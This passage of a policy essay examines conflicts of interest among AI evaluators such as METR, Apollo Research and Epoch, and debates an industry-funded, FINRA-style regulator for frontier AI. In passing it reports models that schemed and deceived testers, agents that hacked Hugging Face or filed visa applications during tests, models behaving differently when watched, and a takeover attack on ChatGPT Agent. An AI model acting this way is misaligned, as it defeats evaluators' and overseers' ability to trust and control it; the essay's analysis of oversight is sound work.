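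Anthropic's trustees are under considerable pressure. According to Mowshowitz, the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it tells investors it will lose to its rivals otherwise. He also thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. If he is right, the trustees might be impartial about a dangerous model and still not recognize the danger.

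### Evaluators who refuse developers' fees

METR, a California nonprofit, tests how well AI models carry out long and difficult tasks, and whether they might escape human control. According to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), METR has said that it takes no funding from frontier developers. Donors pay for its work. This removes the clearest reason for leniency, because METR doesn't lose a fee if a developer dislikes its findings.

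METR has accepted free model access and computing power from developers, and it needs early access to test a model before release. A developer that disliked one report could make the next one harder to produce. The developer can also influence what METR publishes. When METR reported on OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text because OpenAI had shared confidential information. OpenAI had a legitimate reason to protect its secrets, but readers can't tell what METR would have written without the review.

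Some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluators are too closely tied to the top AI companies, according to Curi. METR helped investigate the Hugging Face hack, and one of the lead outside investigators is married to Christiano, the new OpenAI Foundation director. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. If nobody expected the appointment during the investigation, it can't have influenced the findings. An Anthropic employee has also recently moved to METR.

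Christiano's career shows how hard it is to find an expert without such connections. He worked at OpenAI and later founded the research group that METR grew out of. He was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Trust, then led AI safety work at the US government's testing institute. The researchers and companies that Curi describes reply that their field has always been small, and that people who have worked for developers are well suited to evaluating models. This is a fair point about expertise, but a former employee who keeps company shares has a stake in the verdict even if his new employer refuses the company's money. Evaluators could have staff sell such shares or step aside from work on their old employer.

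Apollo Research tests whether AI models deceive or scheme against the people using them. It has tested OpenAI's models and also published safety research jointly with the company, so it is partly a collaborator. Collaboration gives Apollo's researchers access that an outsider would struggle to get, but it also gives them more to lose from a bitter dispute, whether or not anyone pays them a fee.

Even so, Apollo has given developers unwelcome advice. In 2025 it tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, found that the model schemed and deceived at high rates, and advised against deploying that version inside or outside the company. Anthropic trained the model further and published the advice when it released the final version. Apollo had no power to stop the release, and Anthropic could have withheld the advice. The episode is good evidence that an evaluator with close ties to a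 developer can be candid, though a developer has less reason to publish a warning about a model it hasn't fixed.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to develop standards for auditing frontier developers. AVERI doesn't sell audits itself. It had raised about $7.5 million by then, mainly from foundations and wealthy individuals. Current and former employees of frontier developers also donated, though no executives did. So did the AI Underwriting Company, which insures AI products and runs a certification program for them.

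An insurer would profit if more companies needed certificates, but it has some reason to want accurate audits because it loses money when a certified product causes harm. Employees who own shares in a developer have a more obvious conflict, though those who donate to an auditing institute are probably among the strongest supporters of strict audits. Since AVERI doesn't rule on particular models, neither group of donors can profit directly from a favorable verdict.

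The Federation of American Scientists complains in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that safety claims about AI rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on outside vendors that the companies select. This is slightly overstated, because government institutes also test some models. Still, the complaint applies even to evaluators that refuse fees, because a developer can choose which of them get access and avoid any group it expects to write a harsh report.

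Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that in September 2026 Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators more access by placing them inside frontier developers. At Anthropic, they would see about as much as the company's own risk teams and could publish what they found. Anthropic could remove information that was secret for security, legal or business reasons, but not a finding just because it was unfavorable. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's stock filing says it will let in such evaluators whatever its competitors do.

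Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that this plan was naive. Auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with a company's staff become their friends, he said, and then find it hard to criticize them. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." Both objections could apply even to an evaluator with no financial stake in the company.

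The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has faced the same difficulty, so it moves its full-time plant inspectors to another reactor after several years to keep them from growing too close to the staff. Evaluators at AI developers could rotate too. The greater weakness in Amodei's plan is that Anthropic would decide what to remove from the reports. Edwards expects these decisions to be political and commercial. An outside referee who saw the full report could check whether Anthropic was keeping its promise.

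Access doesn't guarantee an accurate test, because some models behave differently depending on who appears to be using them. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while changing the apparent identity of the user. The differences were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people who seemed to work for AI companies. An evaluator who works inside a developer might therefore see slightly better behavior than the public does.

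### When a developer paid for the exam

OpenAI's role in a mathematics test shows how funding and access can affect confidence in a result even without evidence of cheating. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, released the test, FrontierMath, in November 2024. It consisted of several hundred very hard problems written by mathematicians, and Epoch kept almost all of them secret because a model trained on the answers could score well without much mathematical ability.

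On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems, up from less than 2% for earlier models. That day Epoch disclosed in a revised version of its paper that OpenAI had funded the test. OpenAI also had most of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the funding or OpenAI's access.

Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, said Epoch's contract had prevented the organization from revealing OpenAI's involvement until about the time of the o3 announcement. He admitted Epoch should have insisted on telling the contributors sooner. He also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems.

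OpenAI had an interest in a high score, and Epoch had an interest in keeping a customer. No evidence has emerged that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers. But even without training on the answers, a developer that has the test could, for example, compare several versions of a model on the problems and release the one that did best. This would make the model look better on this test than on new problems of the same difficulty.

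In April 2025, Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to the public and measured a score of about 10%, lower than the score OpenAI had reported. The gap is poor evidence of dishonesty because the two tests weren't the same. OpenAI had probably let the model do much more computing on each problem, the public version was a different model, and Epoch used a newer set of problems. The gap does show how much a company can raise its score through legitimate choices about how to run a test.

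Epoch now discloses OpenAI's funding and access alongside the test. It also did not give OpenAI the solutions to about 50 problems, so that anyone could compare a model's scores on those problems with its scores on the ones whose solutions OpenAI had. An unusually large gap would suggest that access had helped.

Fifty problems can reveal only a fairly large advantage. Suppose a model solves 40% of 250 problems whose solutions the developer has. By chance alone, its score on 50 equally hard problems could differ by as much as 15 percentage points. (The standard error of the difference is √(0.24 ÷ 250 + 0.24 ÷ 50), or about 7.6 points, and the 95% range is roughly twice that.) A single test would probably not detect a ten-point gain from that access.

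In 2026 Epoch also introduced a set of unsolved math problems, with ways to check answers by computer. A sponsor can't obtain the solutions in advance if nobody has them. This works well for some kinds of mathematics, but most safety questions don't have an answer that a computer can check.

A developer wants a high score on a math test, but usually wants a low one on a test of whether its model can help make a biological weapon or deceive users. Early access to the questions could help in either case, since a developer could train a model to refuse the specific requests in a safety test without making it much safer in general. The lesson of FrontierMath for safety evaluators is therefore to keep some questions from every developer, including any that helps pay for the test.

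### An industry group and government testers

OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its members pay for it and have representatives on its board. The Forum publishes advice on testing and managing dangerous capabilities, and its members have agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses in their models. They also helped set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research.

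The Forum can't stop a member from releasing a model, and it doesn't grade or punish its members. This makes it more like the early Responsible Care program than FINRA. It may still help prevent accidents, as that program seems to have done, because AI developers have good reason to warn each other about weaknesses that hackers could exploit.

Four of the Forum's six members signed the White House accord, but Amazon and Microsoft didn't. Nvidia and SpaceX signed it but weren't Forum members. The accord's signers have also promised to meet and set standards, so frontier developers may end up writing their own rules in two overlapping groups. Neither group gives a vote to the people who would bear most of the harm from a weak rule.

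According to Curi, Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers could review each other's models, but some people consider this unlikely because the companies compete fiercely. Each developer would also gain from delaying its competitors, which would make its verdicts hard to trust.

The American and British governments pay their AI testers from public funds. Britain's testers work at what is now the AI Security Institute, set up in 2023. The American testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, the federal standards agency. Neither institute sells its services to developers, so their budgets don't depend on developers' fees. Civil service rules also limit what their employees can own.

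The government institutes' access to unreleased models has been much less secure than their funding. Leading developers said in November 2023 that they would let governments test new models, but Politico reported in April 2024 that several had released models without first giving the British institute access. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. The two institutes then tested models from both companies before release, but neither institute had the power to block a release.

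A tester who relies on an invitation has some of the same reasons to be lenient as one who relies on a fee. If a harsh report might end his access, he may soften it or give the company a long time to respond. A government has more leverage than a private evaluator, because it can buy the company's products or propose laws the company dislikes. But it must be willing to use that leverage, and Trump said on the day he signed the accord that he would "never stifle the growth" of AI.

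The testers have been most successful when the developer also wanted a problem fixed. In 2025 the American institute found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that could use a computer on a customer's behalf. An attacker could have combined them with another trick to take control of the system, which worked about half the time in the institute's tests. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. It had good reason to, since customers wouldn't want an agent that hackers could take over, and it could make the repair without withdrawing the product.

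## Would an industry-funded regulator for frontier AI repeat these failures?

In the United States, government testers still depend on developers to invite them. During 2026 the head of Google DeepMind, the Treasury secretary and several policy writers proposed an industry-funded regulator modeled on FINRA, the stockbrokers' self-regulator. Such a body could avoid some of the failures of FINRA and its predecessor if a capable government agency checked its work. But the version that three developers are now planning has no government supervisor.

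### What Hassabis proposed

Demis Hassabis is the chief executive of Google DeepMind, which builds Google's AI models. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 14, 2026), he called on the United States to create a "Standards Body" for frontier AI. It could be a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organization (SRO), but the federal government would oversee it either way.

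Most of the money for Hassabis's proposed regulator would probably come from industry, because the regulator would need to hire excellent engineers and run large tests. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Hassabis doesn't say how many seats the companies would have, who would appoint the independent members, or whether those members would form a majority. At the NASD, FINRA's predecessor, control of the committees largely determined which dealers faced discipline.

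The body would choose benchmarks and set the scores that make a model "Frontier-class." At first, developers of such models would voluntarily share them for review up to 30 days before release. The tests would check for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. Once the process had proved "effective and robust," a model would have to pass before its developer could release it in the United States. Hassabis doesn't say who would decide when the process had met that standard. If the board decided, companies on it could keep the review voluntary by insisting that the tests weren't ready.

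Developers would also help design the first tests. Later the body would write its own tests and keep them secret, which would make it harder to train a model to pass them. In an emergency, it could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) also describes this power.

A review before release would miss some of the dangers that have worried people most this year, because a company can cause them without releasing anything. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during a security test. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the first case to reach the government's new AI task force involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

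### How the government's plan became the companies' plan

Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop it. According to Thomas's Lawfare essay *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026), the new regulator would have reported to the SEC, which also supervises FINRA.

The plan then stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (李), a Chinese summary of the same news, adds that the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

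On September 15, OpenAI said that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to launch it without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

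The authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. The working group hadn't decided whether the authority should test models itself, and reports of the plan didn't describe any enforcement powers. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano of the OpenAI Foundation's board, though 李 notes that some candidates had not yet been approached. A paid post would give Barnes the kind of financial tie to developers that METR tries to avoid.

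The September accord allowed for this plan by encouraging its six signers to set standards together. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* predicts that Jay Clayton, who leads the government's AI task force, will implicitly approve an industry SRO. When Trump appointed Clayton in October, he said the task force would consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

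The task force adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days, until February 12, 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. It has asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks, including "model control and accountability." It is also building a system for developers to report hacks and other failures early. According to a White House account, the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

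The task force's leaders have warned developers that they won't tolerate late notification or a failure to take responsibility, and they have some means of enforcing this. Earlier in 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable its Fable 5 model, and the White House put similar pressure on OpenAI. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions, according to Thomas. Developers therefore have reason to fear the government, but they can't easily predict what will provoke a response or what would satisfy officials.

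### A stock exchange tries its own rules

Stock exchanges are supervised SROs too, and one of them, the Long-Term Stock Exchange (LTSE), has filed proposed AI safety standards with the SEC, according to a press release in Traders Magazine, *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026). The standards would require an annual independent examination of companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, along with public reporting. LTSE says it is the only SEC-approved exchange whose listing standards codify long-term principles.

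The SEC supervises exchanges, so this plan has the government backing that the three developers' plan lacks. But an exchange's listing rules apply only to companies that list there, and a developer that dislikes them can choose another exchange. The companies most willing to be examined may be those that need it least. The rules would matter much more if the New York Stock Exchange or Nasdaq adopted them, especially now that Anthropic plans to sell shares to the public. Their effect would still depend heavily on who picked and paid the examiners.

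### The case for a supervised SRO

Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate who proposed a FINRA for AI in April 2026, makes the most detailed case for an industry-funded regulator. He argues that an SRO can write rules faster than a government agency and can pay engineers the roughly $1 million a year they can earn elsewhere. Congress could in theory give a government agency the same freedom, but he says it has never done so, while it has repeatedly created SROs for industries such as finance and electricity. He also thinks an SRO would be better than this year's improvised restrictions.

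Thomas admits that industry might capture such a body, and he proposes to guard against this through careful design. Membership would be compulsory for organizations with a model that took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, a level that only a handful of current models reach. The supervising agency would control this threshold, because existing members would be tempted to set it to suit themselves. He would build the agency from the American government's testing institute rather than the SEC, which lacks the technical skill and security clearances to evaluate models.

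The agency could tell the SRO to write a rule by a deadline and write one itself if the SRO's response was inadequate. It could also punish developers directly and sanction the SRO for failing to enforce its rules. These powers resemble the threat of government action that keeps the SRO strict in the DeMarzo model.

Independent members would outnumber industry members on the board by two or three. A new independent member would need the support of a majority of each group, and the agency could veto the choice. FINRA's arbitration cases suggest that letting both sides help choose arbitrators can produce moderate ones if both sides know the candidates well. But if industry held six seats, any three of its members could block a candidate, because a 3–3 tie isn't a majority. Candidates would therefore have reason to avoid offending developers. Each new independent member would later help choose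 others, so a small bias in the first choices could grow.

The money would come from a compulsory charge on companies that sell computing power, with upper and lower limits set by law. Thomas expects this to weaken individual developers' influence over the budget. The effect might be smaller than he hopes, because the largest sellers include Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Google is itself a developer, Google and Amazon each own part of Anthropic, and Microsoft owns part of OpenAI. Still, these companies couldn't threaten to withhold a compulsory charge, and that probably matters more than where the money comes from.

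### Should industry pay for the standards?

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written by a group that includes former chief AI officials at the National Security Agency and NIST, proposes a stricter rule. It would ban industry money from any work on what counts as "safe" or "tested," but companies could pay for shared testing tools. It also calls for the regulator to have guaranteed access to models. Developers now grant that access one release at a time.

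They compare industry funding to the issuer-pays system for credit ratings. The comparison is only partly fair to a supervised self-regulator. An issuer could give its next deal to another rating agency, but a developer couldn't replace a regulator it was legally required to obey. Compulsory fees also fund the board that inspects American auditors. The three developers' own authority is much more like the rating agencies if its members can leave or cut their contributions when they dislike its standards.

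In its October article, the Council on Foreign Relations proposes a second class of members, including hospitals and banks that use AI, government laboratories and public interest groups. They would advise on standards, and could go public or appeal to a government overseer if the SRO ignored them. These members would have a reason to object to a weak standard, but they would need access to the developers' test results to do so effectively.

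### Would several regulators be better?

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, doubts that an AI regulator modeled on FINRA would stay fast or private for long. In the 1930s, the chairman of the SEC said the government should let stock exchanges take the lead and keep a shotgun "behind the door." But self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more control over exchanges' rules and penalties. Cato expects a powerful AI regulator to come under similar government control.

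Nasdaq's dealers kept spreads artificially wide in the early 1990s, more than 15 years after Congress strengthened the SEC. In that case the SEC learned too little, too late, so the history doesn't show that it had too much control. An AI supervisor with strong formal powers could also learn too little, too late.

Cato would divide the work among smaller private bodies, each under a government agency that already knows the subject. One might test for cyber risks under the federal cybersecurity agency, and another for biological risks under the health department. The government would keep the power to block a model or punish a company. Its AI testing institute would decide which models count as frontier models and set a minimum level of testing.

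Specialized bodies could do better work than one that tries to cover everything, but some dangers would concern more than one of them. A model that deceives its testers, for example, could undermine all their results. Cato also wants evaluators to compete. It acknowledges that companies might shop for the easiest evaluator, but relies on minimum standards to prevent this and perhaps worries too little about it. Gujarat's auditors also had to follow detailed rules, but many recorded false readings because their clients could hire someone else. Assigning evaluators at random would keep several of them in business without letting developers choose.

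Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, proposed another system with several private regulators in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would license private bodies to certify developers that chose to take part. A developer that met a body's standards would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing its models.

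This gives companies a reason to join without forcing them, whereas Responsible Care, the chemical industry's program, offered members little more than a good reputation. But it would also remove an outside check, because a person harmed by misuse of a certified model could no longer sue the developer over that misuse. A lenient certificate would therefore be worth even more to the developer than an ordinary favorable audit. The government would have to watch the certifiers closely and be willing to withdraw one's license, even if that could expose several large companies to lawsuits at once.

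### The constitutional objection

A self-regulator that can keep a product off the market has a power that normally belongs to government. In *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court concluded that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm through a fast-track process before the SEC reviewed the case. A ruling that blocked a frontier model could cost its developer far more than expulsion costs a small brokerage. The Cato Institute argues that courts would therefore demand close government supervision, which would slow the regulator down.

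Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, goes further and argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional. Under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, the president must usually nominate officials who exercise significant executive power, and the Senate must confirm them. FINRA's staff help to enforce federal law without any such appointment. Morgan's employer, the Washington Legal Foundation, has made the same argument in a brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*. Because he is an advocate in an unresolved dispute and FINRA continues to operate, Congress need not treat the question as settled.

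The objection is still awkward for Thomas, who favors an SRO partly because the president couldn't remove its board, whereas the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies. Morgan objects to this very independence. Congress could reduce the risk by leaving final decisions on blocked releases and large fines to the supervising agency, but a president could then influence those decisions.

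The three developers' authority largely avoids the problem because it would exercise no government power. The law thus makes it easiest to create the kind of regulator least able to restrain its members.

### A few developers and thousands of brokers

FINRA has thousands of member firms, so it can expel one without much harm to investors or to its own budget. An AI regulator might start with three to six members. If six paid equal shares, each would provide about 17% of the budget. Expelling one would lose that money and take some of the world's most widely used models off the market, so the regulator would be reluctant to do it, and everyone would know that.

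A small group can also sustain a tacit agreement more easily. On Nasdaq, peer pressure kept quotes wide even among a larger group of dealers. Electing the industry's board members, as Thomas suggests, wouldn't change much if six companies were choosing five or six people.

Having only a few major developers also has advantages. They share some of the nuclear utilities' reasons to watch each other, and a small group is easier to watch. A supervisor could also repeat some of the tests on every major model. In Gujarat, rechecking a fifth of auditors' readings helped make the auditors far more honest.

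### Harms that nobody reports

Brokers' customers can often see that money is missing and complain. Some AI failures, such as a hack, are just as visible, but others may have no identifiable victim until the damage is severe. A regulator could therefore be too lenient for years and still look successful, much as nuclear plants can run for decades without anyone learning how close they came to a meltdown.

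Testing helps less with rare failures than with common ones. If a model completes 1,000 realistic trials without a dangerous failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence). At a million uses a day, that would be 3,000 failures. A model that behaved differently under test could fail even more often in use. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that there is no settled science of testing frontier models, and that a certificate may become outdated when the model changes.

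Minor incidents can partly make up for this, just as unplanned shutdowns give warning of trouble at a nuclear plant. The task force's reporting system could collect them across companies. But it would depend on developers reporting their own incidents honestly, so the government would need some way to find the ones they left out.

### Can the supervisor check the work?

An AI supervisor would need broad access to developers' internal records, and people who could interpret them, to avoid learning of problems as late as the SEC did at Nasdaq.

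If Thomas is right that government agencies can't afford the best engineers, the agency that supervises his SRO can't afford them either. According to 李, some members of the three developers' working group already doubt that the government's testing institute has enough resources.

The gap may be manageable, because checking a sample of someone else's work takes fewer people than doing it all. The supervisor would have to repeat some of the SRO's tests, or it would know little more than the SRO chose to tell it. It could hire contractors for the difficult tests, or charge the SRO for them. It would still need a few experts who could tell when a clean result looked suspicious, and a president willing to let them act.

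### Speed and rivals

Every developer gains from quick reviews of its own models, although it may be happy to see a rival's review take longer. Thomas thinks this rivalry would encourage enforcement, because any given rule will always benefit some company. He is probably right about rules that suit one company's technology and not another's, but developers have much less reason to disagree about how long and difficult reviews should be in general.

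Competitive pressure might also make AI companies want a strict common rule. Hassabis complains that companies are in an "extremely intense" race, and a company that would lose customers by slowing down alone might gladly slow down if everybody else had to. An SRO could make such an agreement possible, though it would need protection from antitrust law. It would also have to bind developers that didn't want to slow down and foreign companies that might ignore it.

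An agreement among competitors to sell less, or later, can be good for safety and also profitable for them. The public would have trouble telling a justified delay from an ordinary cartel unless someone outside the industry decided when the danger was serious enough to justify waiting.

The regulator's rules could also keep out newer competitors. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, including those from startups and universities, and Thomas argues that taking part would cost very little compared with training a frontier model. These are good answers to the claim that fees or paperwork would ruin small companies.

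They don't help a frontier developer whose business works differently. Suppose the SRO required developers to monitor how customers used a model after release. A company that runs its model on its own computers could comply easily, but one that publishes the model for anyone to download could not. The rule might be justified, since nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have copied it, but it would also remove a competitor that gives away what SRO members sell. The steel makers who voted against plastic conduit also had both a plausible safety concern and a large financial interest.

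Hassabis suggests putting open-source representatives on the board, where they could at least object to such a rule. Thomas would instead leave rules for open models to the supervising agency, which seems safer because the agency has no product to protect. The three developers' authority is expected to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of its first round of assessments, but its standards could apply to them later. According to 李, some people in the industry fear that those left out will have little say in writing the standards.

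### What a 30-day delay is worth

To make a developer wait for a review, a penalty might need to exceed the revenue the developer would lose by waiting. A company with $50 billion of annual revenue, about OpenAI's rate at the end of November 2026 according to The Wall Street Journal, takes in about $4.1 billion in 30 days (50 × 30 ÷ 365). Most of that would arrive anyway, because customers would keep paying for existing models. If a tenth depended on the new model, a 30-day delay would cost roughly $0.4 billion.

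California's frontier AI law, by comparison, allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. It would take about 400 such fines to equal the cost of the delay, so a fine of that size couldn't by itself make a developer of this size wait. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how California applies the law will also affect AI policy elsewhere.

The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines on developers of general-purpose models, up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For this company the maximum is $1.5 billion, or about 11 days of revenue. A fine deters the company only if it thinks it is likely enough to be caught. The table shows how high the chance of being caught must be for the maximum fine to outweigh the gain from skipping a 30-day review.

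| Share of revenue that depends on the new model | Cost of a 30-day delay | Chance of the maximum fine needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.4 billion | 27% |
| 25% | $1.0 billion | 68% |
| 37% | $1.5 billion | About 100% |
| 100% | $4.1 billion | No chance is high enough |

The maximum fine also depends on the previous financial year's revenue, which is lower than current revenue for a company growing this fast. If revenue had doubled from $25 billion, the largest possible fine would be $0.75 billion, and the chance needed in the first row would rise to 55%.

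The penalty from a temporary ban would rise with the company's gain from skipping review. If the supervisor took an unreviewed model off the market for 90 days, the company would lose three times what it had gained by skipping the 30-day review, whatever share of revenue the model earned. A one-in-three chance of such a ban would therefore be enough to offset the gain. But the supervisor might hesitate to withdraw a model that millions of people and companies already used, because of the disruption.

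Like the comparison of bribes and token prices in UMA's design, this calculation treats the decision as purely financial. It probably overstates the cost of waiting. It counts revenue without subtracting the cost of running the new model, and some customers would wait a month and then buy. Thirty days is the most that Hassabis proposes, and the review could overlap with the company's own tests. If rivals faced similar delays, fewer customers would switch.

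Waiting could also cost more than the table shows. A company that released its model second might permanently lose customers, or lose investors just before selling shares. But a developer caught evading a review would risk its reputation and government contracts as well as a fine. The share of revenue that depends on a new model is a guess, and every result in the table changes with it.

Members would be most likely to press a regulator for faster reviews. At a rough $1 million each, 200 engineers would cost $200 million a year, about half of what one company loses from a single 30-day delay in the first row. Developers would therefore have good reason to fund the regulator generously if that sped up reviews, so a large budget would be poor evidence of its independence. Better evidence would be how often it used the full 30 days and whether it had ever failed a model that a member was eager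 to release.
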